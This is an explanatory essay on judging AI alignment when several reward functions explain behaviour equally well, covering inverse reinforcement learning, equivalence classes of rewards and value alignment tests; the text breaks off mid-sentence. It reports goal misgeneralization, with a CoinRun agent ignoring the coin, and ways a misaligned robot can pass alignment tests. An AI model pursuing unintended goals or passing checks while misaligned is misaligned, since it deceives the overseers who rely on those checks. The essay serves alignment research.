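# Judging whether an AI system is aligned when several reward functions explain its behaviour equally well

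## The problem and the concepts it needs

An AI system is usually called aligned when it pursues the goals that its designers or users intend. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, researchers represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step the system takes. A system "has" a reward function if an observer can explain its behaviour as the pursuit of a high total of these numbers. Behaviour rarely singles out one such function. If several explain it equally well and only one is intended, whether the observer judges the system aligned depends on which function the observer ascribes to it.

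In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Collecting the coin gave the only reward, 10 points, and ended the level. The system learned to reach the coin reliably. One reward function that predicts this behaviour rewards getting the coin, as the designers intended. Another rewards reaching the right-hand end. The two are equivalent on the training levels because getting to the right is the same event as getting the coin, as a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), explains.

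Many other reward functions also fit the behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of c for the coin and e for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels the system always receives both together, so every pair (c, e) that adds up to 10 gives the same total for every possible run. The intended function is (10, 0) and the alternative is (0, 10), but (−5, 15) fits just as well, although it penalises the coin. When the coin is in the middle of the level, (10, 0) rewards a run to the coin most, (0, 10) a run to the far end, and (−5, 15) a run to the far end that avoids the coin if the detour is short.

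When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the system generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* reports that a system trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, little better than the 55.50% of a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. These results counted against the intended reward function but left more than one other explanation. The system might have been heading right or heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation over the second.

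### States, actions and returns

Theorists usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard version. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment; in CoinRun it would include the layout of the level and the positions of the player, the enemies and the coin. An action is something the system can do in a state, such as jump. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. The process also needs a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

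All of this together is the environment. The reward function R is separate from it, and gives a number R(s, a, s′) to the step from state s, by way of action a, to the next state s′. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return, while the same reward on the fifth step adds about 6.6. A system therefore gets a higher return by reaching the same reward sooner.

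A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy or the environment may be random, so one policy can produce many different runs. Its expected return is the average return over these runs, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies. If two routes to the coin are equally short and equally safe, one optimal policy takes the first, another takes the second, and a third picks between them at random.

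### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, trying to infer the reward function from behaviour in a known environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard of success depends on the purpose. A wrong reward function is acceptable if the only aim is to imitate a demonstrator and the imitation is good. But judging alignment requires understanding what an agent is trying to achieve, so the reward function has to be right.

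The inference also requires an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest model is a perfect optimiser, which follows an optimal policy. Other models describe a noisy agent, which usually takes the better action but sometimes errs, and errs less often when more is at stake. The choice of model affects which reward functions an observer can tell apart. A perfect optimiser would behave the same whether a coin was worth 10 or 20, but a noisy agent would make fewer mistakes if it was worth 20.

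*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first paper to set out the problem formally, characterised the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Ng and Russell found that this set is large and called this "degeneracy". *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates this characterisation for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks has an expected return at least as high as any other action's, assuming that the agent follows the policy afterwards. In a known environment, each of these expected returns is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities, each requiring some weighted sum of rewards to be at least zero. Every reward function that satisfies all of them is a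 candidate.

Inequalities of this form always have many solutions. Doubling a solution gives another, and so does adding two solutions together. Setting every reward to zero also works, whatever the observed policy, because each inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 0. An agent that gets zero reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything it does is optimal.

The all-zero function fits the behaviour only weakly, because it permits every policy, including the observed one, while a reward for the coin permits only policies that go for the coin. Observational equivalence is stricter. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data from a given source in a given environment, and an equivalence class contains all the functions that are equivalent to one another in this way. On the CoinRun training levels, the class of the intended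 function includes the pair (−5, 15) and excludes the all-zero function. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrows it only to a class with several members.

Excluding the all-zero function does not remove the problem. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The observed policy is optimal under both explanations, but they imply different behaviour in a maze where x is far away and y is close. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent turns out to prefer y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

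### A harmless kind of ambiguity

Economists have long worked with a milder form of this indeterminacy. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms of consistency, then some utility function represents them, meaning that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the preferences it represents. Suppose a person can choose between a sure outcome with utility 4 and a gamble with an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 10. The person prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 5. Doubling every utility and adding 3 gives the gamble an expected utility of 13 and the sure outcome a utility of 11, so the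 preference is the same.

This remaining freedom is harmless because the theorem takes as given the person's preferences over all lotteries, including those that nobody will ever offer. Any two utility functions that represent these preferences imply the same choice in every possible case. An observer who has watched a system in one environment has much less information.

Some differences between reward functions are similarly harmless. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that rescaling a reward function, or adding a constant to the reward of every state, always gives an equivalent one. They treat this part of the ambiguity as a matter of representation, like counting in dollars or cents. The ambiguity about squares x and y is different because it concerns what the agent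 would do in other environments.

Whether rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it is harmless depends on the setting. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose unknown, lasting concerns combine with a known reward for the task at hand. There, only adding a constant to the unknown part is harmless, because doubling that part would double its weight against the task reward and could change the person's choices. In other settings, adding a constant can also change behaviour. In a game that stops when the player takes the coin, an extra point for every step would reward the player for delaying.

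*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of mathematical work on these questions, points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem makes several assumptions that fail in reinforcement learning, so it does not guarantee that a reward function can express every reasonable set of preferences. The overview also explains why numerical closeness is a poor test of whether two reward functions represent the same goal. Two functions can be very far apart and rank all policies identically, or very close together and rank them in opposite orders, as when one gives a reward of 0.001 for the coin and the other gives a penalty of 0.001 for it.

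### The proposal and the main worry about it

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by suggesting heuristics that pick the candidate reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. A lot of later work also relied on selection rules. Selecting a function by rule is reasonable when the aim is imitation, but it is a weak basis for calling a system aligned, because a different rule might select a different function and reverse the verdict.

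Alternatively, an evaluator can consider the whole equivalence class instead of selecting one reward function from it. For each member, the evaluator checks whether a system with that reward function would count as aligned with a stated intended reward function in a stated environment. This check requires a formal definition of alignment, and more than one is available. The evaluator calls the system aligned only if it would count as aligned under every member. A verdict that is the same for every member is an invariant verdict. If the verdict is "aligned" for some members and "misaligned" for others, the evidence does not justify either.

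Skalse and colleagues explain when ambiguity about the reward function is tolerable. Suppose someone wants to use a learned reward function to compute something, such as an optimal policy. If any two reward functions that agree on the data also lead to the same result, the person can safely use either without knowing which is the true one. The proposal applies this reasoning to alignment, where the result to compute is the verdict on whether the system is aligned.

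Inverse reinforcement learning is most appealing for systems whose goals nobody can look up. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which applies it to language models, points out that training shapes these models' goals without explicitly encoding them. It criticises existing methods for returning a single, potentially overconfident estimate of the reward function when several would explain the same outputs. Knowing the reward function used in training does not reveal a system's goals either. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their system only for reaching the coin, and it still ran past it.

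The main worry is that reward functions equivalent in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that some differences between reward functions never change the optimal policy. Examples are rescaling and potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. Many other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the observer never saw. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a similar point about behavioural tests of language models. Passing a test leaves a class of hypotheses about the model that agree on the test and may diverge outside it.

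Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this worry precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" serves as a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. An evaluator who judged alignment only by performance in such mazes would see good conduct under either reward function and pass the system, though moving the cheese could reverse that verdict.

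One response is to count reward functions as equivalent only if they agree in every environment. Amin and colleagues argue for a standard of this kind. In their setting, identifying this class of reward functions is enough for perfect generalisation to new tasks, and any remaining ambiguity has no practical consequence. But they also show that watching behaviour in a single task cannot identify the class. Evidence from one environment can only support a broader class, whose members may disagree when the environment changes. How much the proposal achieves depends largely on how close an evaluator can get to identifying the class that agrees in every environment.

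Under the proposal, the evaluator states the intended reward function, the environment and the behavioural model, then works out which reward functions fit the evidence equally well. The evaluator checks the verdict for every reward function in this class and repeats the check in a changed environment. The evaluator also has to allow for the possibility that the system may not be pursuing any reward. If the verdicts differ, further evidence may narrow the class. If they still differ, the evaluator has to decide what to report.

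## Finding which reward functions fit the evidence

Before checking a verdict across an equivalence class, an evaluator has to find the class. Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions never affect the data for the most common kinds of evidence. Their results assume unlimited data and an agent that follows the assumed behavioural model perfectly, so they describe the smallest class each kind of evidence can leave. An evaluator with a finite sample faces a larger class.

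### Evidence as a function of the reward

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to everything an observer with unlimited data would see if R were the agent's true reward function. This output, f(R), is a policy if the observer watches an agent act, or a ranking if the observer sees someone rank pairs of runs. Two reward functions are equivalent for a source if f(R₁) = f(R₂), so each source divides the set of all reward functions into non-overlapping classes.

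This also gives a way to compare sources. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if any two reward functions that produce the same data from f also produce the same data from g. Each class of f then lies inside a class of g. This holds whenever an observer can compute g(R) from f(R). For example, the exact return of every run is no more ambiguous than a ranking of the runs, because anyone who knows the returns can work out the ranking. Some pairs of sources are not comparable, because each distinguishes reward functions that the other does not.

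An alignment verdict fits the same scheme, as a function that takes a reward function and returns "aligned", "misaligned" or "neither". A source is sufficient for the verdict if all the reward functions within each of its classes get the same verdict. This condition is demanding because it covers every possible system. To judge one particular system, an evaluator needs agreement only within the class that fits that system's data.

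### The ask-or-act example

Consider an assistant that faces a single decision. It can ask its user for instructions or act at once, and either choice ends the episode. Asking gives a reward of 1. Acting ends well with probability 0.9 and in harm with probability 0.1. The designers intend a reward of 2 for the good ending and −10 for harm, so the expected reward of acting is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8.

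Asking is better by 0.2, and a perfect optimiser would always ask.

Now suppose that the assistant chooses noisily. A standard model of noisy choice, the Boltzmann-rational policy, starts from the advantage A(s, a) of each action. This is the expected return of taking action a in state s, minus the expected return of the best action there, assuming that the agent chooses optimally afterwards. The best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The probability of an action is

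P(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how reliable the agent is. With β near 0 the agent picks almost at random, and with a very large β it almost always picks the best action. Let β be 5. Asking has an advantage of 0 and acting has an advantage of −0.2, so

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.2)) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731.

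Over a thousand such decisions, an observer would expect about 731 requests for instructions, 242 good outcomes and 27 harms. Only the split between asking and acting depends on the assistant's reward function. One in ten decisions to act leads to harm whatever the reward function is, so that proportion is not evidence about the assistant's attitude to harm.

An observer who knows β can run the calculation backwards. The logarithm of the odds, log(0.731 / 0.269), is 1, and dividing it by 5 gives a difference of 0.2 between the two actions. If asking is worth 1, acting must be worth 0.8 on average. Let x be the reward for the good ending and y the reward for harm. Every pair (x, y) with

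0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8

fits the data. These pairs form the line y = 8 − 9x, which contains the intended pair (2, −10). It also contains (0.8, 0.8), under which both endings are worth the same, and (0, 8), which gives nothing for the good ending and a large reward for harm. An assistant with the reward function (0, 8) would also ask exactly 73.1% of the time. Harm is worth 8 to it but is so unlikely that acting is worth only 0.8, less than the sure reward for asking. Every pair on the line with x below 0.8 ranks harm above the good ending.

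### Changes that leave the data the same

Skalse and colleagues describe each class by the transformations that turn one member into another. The move from (2, −10) to (0, 8) is a successor redistribution. It shifts reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward fixed:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a,

where E is the average over the next state S′, weighted by the transition probabilities. Behaviour stays the same because an agent that compares actions by their expected return uses only the expected reward of each step. The expected return of an action, also known as its Q-value, is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state onwards. The rewards for particular next states enter this sum only through their average.

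Skalse and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of the Q-values determines the reward function only up to successor redistribution. Anything computed from the Q-values, including the policy of a perfect optimiser or a Boltzmann-rational agent, leaves at least the same ambiguity. An evaluator therefore cannot distinguish (2, −10) from (0, 8) under either behavioural model.

Many researchers let the reward depend only on the state and the action, not on the next state, which rules out successor redistribution. In the ask-or-act example, the evaluator would infer a single reward of 0.8 for acting and could not record whether it came from the good ending or from the harm. The restriction amounts to assuming that the assistant's reward does not depend on which ending follows, but an evaluator would want to find out whether it does.

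Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward function to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping in effect adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. If a run can end, the final state must have a potential of zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The paper studied it as a way to give a learning system extra rewards as hints without changing the task.

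The proof adds up the changes along a run. Over the first n steps, the new return is the old return plus

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next one, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With a discount factor below 1 and a finite number of states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so for a whole run

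G₂ = G₁ − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount on average and the ranking of policies stays the same.

For instance, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a run goes from A to B with a reward of 0, then from B to the end with a reward of 10. Its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the potential is 5 at A, 8 at B and 0 at the end, the rewards become 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and 10 + 0 − 8 = 2, and the return becomes 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 4. The return has fallen by 5, which is the potential of A, and the return of any other run from A would fall by the same amount.

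Potential shaping doesn't change noisy choices either. It lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantages and choice probabilities stay the same. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof for a closely related noisy agent and traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people making a series of choices, such as workers choosing between jobs.

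Ng and colleagues also showed that, when nothing more is known about the environment, only an added reward of this form is sure to preserve the optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a system that was given a different kind of bonus while learning to ride a bicycle and ended up riding in circles. A bonus of the potential form would have cancelled out over each lap, apart from discounting, because a lap ends in the state where it began. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even when certain facts about the transition probabilities are known. Successor redistribution is less general, since it preserves behaviour only for the transition probabilities used to calculate the averages.

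If runs never end, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, because giving every state a potential of k adds (γ − 1)k to each step. If runs can end, the final state's potential is zero, so the last step adds −k instead. Adding the same constant to every reward is then no longer potential shaping, and it can change behaviour.

In the ask-or-act example, only the state where the assistant decides can have a nonzero potential, so shaping subtracts the same number from the rewards for asking, for the good ending and for harm. Fixing the reward for asking at 1 removes this freedom without ruling out any preference between the two actions. Econometricians similarly fix in advance the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor action by Kang. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. With an anchor, a known environment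 and a reward that depends only on state and action, the noisy policy determines the whole reward function. Here it would determine that acting is worth 0.8, but not how that value is divided between x and y.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R₂ = cR₁, with c > 0.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return by c too, so the ranking of runs and policies stays the same. But scaling does change how a noisy chooser with a known β behaves. If every reward in the example doubles, the difference between the actions becomes 0.4 and the assistant asks 88.1% of the time. An observer who did not know β could not tell this assistant from a more reliable one with the original rewards.

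A much larger group of changes keeps only the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues call R₂ the product of an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best expected return that the agent can get from s under the new reward function. The actions that were optimal before still reach this value, and all others fall short of it, by any amount. Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling are all special cases.

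Masking lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set X of steps:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) for every step outside X.

Changing the rewards for a set of steps X leaves the data unchanged if the data never depend on those steps. A step may be impossible, because the action never leads to that next state, or unreachable, because no run from a starting state includes it. The ambiguity in CoinRun is of this kind. On the training levels, no run includes a step that takes a coin in the middle of the level or one that reaches the far end without the coin, so the rewards for both steps can be anything.

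### What each source leaves open

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, potential shaping and successor redistribution are the only changes to the reward function that leave the policy the same. Suppose that two reward functions produce the same policy. An observer can recover the advantages from the logarithms of the choice probabilities, so both reward functions have the same advantages. In each state, their Q-values can then differ only by an amount that is the same for every action. Potential shaping with this amount as the potential makes the Q-values identical, so any remaining difference between the reward functions is a successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues show that these two changes are also the only ones that preserve the maximum causal entropy policy, another common model, which describes an agent that values randomness in its choices as well as reward.

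The table gives their results for this and other sources. The last column applies them to the ask-or-act example, where the true pair is (2, −10) and asking has a fixed reward of 1. "Equal-start shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

| Unlimited evidence | Changes it leaves open | Pairs (x, y) that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping; successor redistribution | 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8 |
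| Runs of a noisily rational agent | The same, plus masking of unreachable steps | 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8 |
| All optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations | 0.9x + 0.1y < 1 |
| Runs of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in the states it visits | 0.9x + 0.1y < 1 |
| Exact returns of full runs | Potential shaping with zero potential in starting states; masking of unreachable steps | (2, −10) only |
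| Noisy comparisons of partial runs | Masking of impossible steps | (2, −10) only |
| Noisy comparisons of full runs | Equal-start shaping; masking of unreachable steps | (2, −10) only |
| Noiseless comparisons of partial runs | At least positive scaling and masking of impossible steps; more in some environments | x > 1 and y < 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of full runs | At least equal-start shaping, positive scaling and masking of unreachable steps; full list unknown | x > 1 and y < 1 |
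| Choices between lotteries over full runs | Equal-start shaping; positive scaling; masking of unreachable steps | (1 + c, 1 − 11c) for any c > 0 |

A policy covers what the agent would do in every state, while runs show only what it does in the states it reaches. The difference is small for a noisily rational agent, which tries every action sooner or later. An optimal agent may visit only a few states, and its runs then place almost no constraint on its reward function in the others, except that the rewards there must be too low to make a detour worthwhile.

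The results for optimal agents assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward function would be a candidate again. The reward functions would also no longer fall into separate classes, because the all-zero function could produce the same behaviour as one that favours asking or one that favours acting, although those two could never produce the same behaviour as each other.

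Two reward functions can produce the same noiseless comparisons of partial runs only if they put the step rewards in the same order and agree on which are zero. How much further the comparisons narrow the choice depends on the environment. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice in a row then gives the same total discounted reward as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so they can only be multiplied by the same positive number.

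These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results for noisy agents to infinite spaces, including continuous ones. It also shows that when the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs. The error measure counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit, so extra runs improve the estimate where the data depend on the reward function but do not help separate equivalent reward functions.

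### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

It may seem odd that a source with errors in it leaves a smaller class than one without. The explanation is that the errors depend on the reward function. In the usual model of noisy comparison, the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs. The logarithm of the odds is β(G₁ − G₂). With β = 1, someone prefers the better run 73.1% of the time if the returns differ by 1, 88.1% if they differ by 2 and 99.3% if they differ by 5. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the size of the difference from the rate of mistakes. A person who never errs prefers the better run every time in all three cases, which reveals only the order.

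Comparisons of partial runs are especially informative because they can include an empty run, which has no steps and a return of zero. Comparing the empty run with a one-step run gives the exact reward for that step.

When outcomes depend on chance, knowing their order is not enough to determine the best action. In the ask-or-act example, noiseless comparisons show that the good ending is better than asking, and asking is better than harm. Rewards of 2 for the good ending and −10 for harm fit this order and make acting worth 0.8, so the assistant should ask. Rewards of 2 and −1 also fit, but they make acting worth 1.7, so it should act. Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as a source that may not be enough to find an optimal policy, even in a fixed environment.

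Choices between lotteries supply the missing information without any noise. An observer could have the agent choose between a sure reward for asking and a gamble between the good ending and harm, and vary the odds until the agent was indifferent. With the intended rewards, the agent is indifferent when the good ending has a probability of 11/12 (about 91.7%). This probability fixes how far harm lies below asking relative to how far the good ending lies above it. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, only the scale and zero point of the returns remain free. Positive scaling changes the scale, and equal-start shaping changes the zero point.

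The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the form of the noise. If someone picked the worse run 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, an observer could not infer the size of the difference from the rate of mistakes. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result also relies on unlimited data. In the example, the returns from the good ending and from harm differ by 12, so with β = 5 the assistant would make the wrong choice between them about once in 10²⁶ comparisons. In practice, an observer would never see a mistake and would learn only the order. The comparisons must also come from the system being evaluated, since a person's rankings are evidence about that person's reward function.

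### Seeing only the best action

The same contrast applies to the assistant's own choices. If it were a perfect optimiser, an observer would see it ask every time and could conclude only that acting is worth less than 1:

0.9x + 0.1y < 1.

The formula for optimality-preserving transformations gives the same condition. If Ψ is 1 in the state where the assistant decides and 0 at the end, asking must yield 1 and acting must yield less than 1.

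For a perfect optimiser, the reward functions that fit the evidence fill the whole region on one side of a line, whereas with noisy choices they all lay on a line. If both rewards lie between −10 and 10, about 56% of all possible pairs fit. The region still contains (2, −10) and (0, 8), but also (0, 0), (−10, 10) and (1, 0). A perfect optimiser asks every time whether acting is almost as good as asking or far worse, so reward functions of both kinds fit.

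Skalse and Abate measure the size of a class by its diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two members, or the limit that these distances approach. The diameter depends on how distance is defined. Even the line for the noisy chooser has an infinite diameter under ordinary numerical distance, but its diameter is zero if the distance between two reward functions is defined as zero whenever they rank all policies in the same order.

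Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. The reward functions that explain a noisily rational agent's behaviour always meet this condition. Those that explain an optimal agent's behaviour may not, because they can share a best policy but rank the others differently. When there is only one decision to make, as here, this can happen only if there are at least three actions. If the assistant could also refuse the task for a reward of 0, then (2, −10) would rank acting above refusing, while (−10, 10) would rank it below, because acting would be worth −8.

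When the only options are asking and acting, a policy that asks with probability p has an expected return of p + 0.8(1 − p) under every pair on the noisy chooser's line. So (2, −10) and (0, 8) give every policy the same expected return in this environment, although the first penalises harm and the second rewards it.

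## Defining "aligned" and checking it across the class

For each reward function that fits the evidence, the evaluator has to decide whether a system with that reward function would count as aligned. Some definitions of "aligned" give the same verdict across a whole equivalence class, and others do not. Four definitions are worth comparing:

- Optimal policies: every policy that is optimal for the system's reward function is also optimal for the intended one.
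- Regret: by the intended reward function, the system's policy loses at most a set amount of expected return compared with the best policy.
- Ranking: the system's reward function and the intended one rank all policies in the same order.
- Content: the two reward functions reward and penalise the same things, such as harm.

### Regret

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, gave formal versions of the regret and optimal-policy definitions. They wanted a kind of driving test that a person could give to any robot to find out, with few questions, whether it was aligned with the person's values. They call a policy π "ε-value aligned" in an environment if

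V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Here V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s, and V^π(s) is the expected return of π from s, both measured by the person's reward function. The left-hand side is the regret, and the alignment is exact if ε is zero.

In the ask-or-act example, the noisy assistant acts 26.9% of the time, and each decision to act reduces the designers' reward by 0.2 on average. Its regret is therefore 0.269 × 0.2 = 0.054, so the assistant counts as aligned if the tolerance is 0.1. This calculation uses the assistant's policy and the intended reward function, (2, −10), but not the assistant's own reward function, so the verdict is the same whether that function is (2, −10), (0.8, 0.8) or (0, 8). With a tolerance of 0.05, the assistant would count as misaligned under all three.

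A tolerance can be invariant and still be too lenient. For example, an assistant that chose by tossing a coin would have a regret of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and would barely pass.

### Optimal policies

The optimal-policy definition applies to a perfect optimiser, which Brown and colleagues call a rational robot. Let OPT(R) be the set of all policies that are optimal for the reward function R. A rational robot with reward function R′ is exactly aligned with a person whose reward function is R if

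OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

A robot can be aligned even if it will only take one of two routes that are equally good for the person. But every policy that is optimal for the robot must also be optimal for the person, because the robot might follow any of them.

Brown and colleagues distinguish two sets of reward functions. The consistent reward set of a policy, which Ng and Russell characterised, contains every reward function for which that policy is optimal. The aligned reward set of R contains every R′ that meets the condition above. The all-zero reward function makes every policy optimal, so it is in the consistent reward set of every policy. It is outside the aligned reward set unless the person is equally happy with every policy.

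The two sets also differ in less extreme cases. If the assistant's reward function is (1, 1), acting and asking are worth the same. Always asking is then optimal, so (1, 1) is consistent with that policy. But always acting is also optimal, and it has a regret of 0.2.

To test whether a robot's reward function is in the aligned reward set, Brown and colleagues assume that the person's and the robot's reward functions are both weighted sums of the same known features. In each state they compare every action that is best for the person with every action that is worse. For each of the two actions, they calculate the expected discounted total of every feature, assuming that the person's optimal policy takes over afterwards. Subtracting the totals for the worse action from those for the better one gives a row of numbers. The rows form a matrix Δ, and a robot with feature weights w′ passes if

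Δw′ > 0,

meaning that every row, multiplied by the weights and added up, gives a positive number. Each row divides the space of possible weights into two halves, and the robot's weights must lie in the correct half every time. The all-zero reward function fails because it gives 0, which is not greater than 0.

The features in the ask-or-act example are asking, the good ending and harm, with weights 1, x and y. Asking has expected totals of (1, 0, 0) and acting has (0, 0.9, 0.1), so the only row is (1, −0.9, −0.1) and the test is

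1 − 0.9x − 0.1y > 0.

This is the same region, 0.9x + 0.1y < 1, that fits a perfect optimiser that always asks. Every reward function in its equivalence class passes, so the verdict doesn't depend on which one is used.

The test is exact if the person has a single best action in every state, as here, but ties cause errors. Suppose two routes are equally good for the person and a third is worse. A robot that ranks the first route highest and the second lowest always takes the first, so it is aligned, but it fails the comparison between the second and the third because it prefers the third. Brown and colleagues allow for such errors by presenting the test as sufficient for alignment but not necessary.

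Ties can also let a misaligned robot pass. Suppose the person wants the robot to go to A and gives no reward for C or D, which the robot could reach through a door. If the optimal policy used to build the test happens to go to C, the test compares A only with C. A robot with a huge reward for D then passes, although it will go through the door to D.

### What the tests found

The test requires the robot's weights or something that constrains them. Brown and colleagues show that a person could ask for the weights, for the rewards in enough states to calculate the weights, for the robot's expected returns, or for its preferences between pairs of runs. Each preference gives one inequality on the weights. Sampled actions are weaker evidence, and no finite number of them can verify exact alignment, because a misaligned robot may happen to choose correctly every time. For example, the noisy assistant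 has a 4.4% chance of asking ten times in a row.

In one simulated grid, the person's reward function gave 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for water. Two questions were enough to verify whether any rational robot was aligned with it. One checked whether the robot would rather go to the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and the other whether it preferred ordinary squares to water.

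They also generated random grids of various sizes, 50 for each combination of size and number of features, and tested robots with randomly chosen reward functions. Tests based on the robots' weights or preferences made no mistakes. Tests based only on actions sometimes passed misaligned robots, although the best of them was nearly perfect. One method was to ask what the robot would do in every state where the choice mattered a lot to the person. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated.

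Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of short drives in a driving simulator. When a simulated person gave the preferences, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions that person had answered. Accuracy meant agreement with a list of more than 1,000 questions produced in the same way, so the result shows that a short test can replace a long one, but not that either test measures regret.

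In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the highest accuracy was 72%. The researchers decided which reward functions were really aligned by looking at the driving each one produced. They called this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver would rarely reach. These experiments, from 2021, used small simulated worlds with features that the tester knew in advance.

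### Why verdicts about policies are invariant

The regret verdict is invariant for a simple reason. Let f(R′) be the policy of a system with reward function R′, and suppose that a rule h gives a verdict for each policy. The verdict for R′ is then h(f(R′)). If R₁ and R₂ are observationally equivalent when the data reveal the whole policy, then f(R₁) = f(R₂), and so

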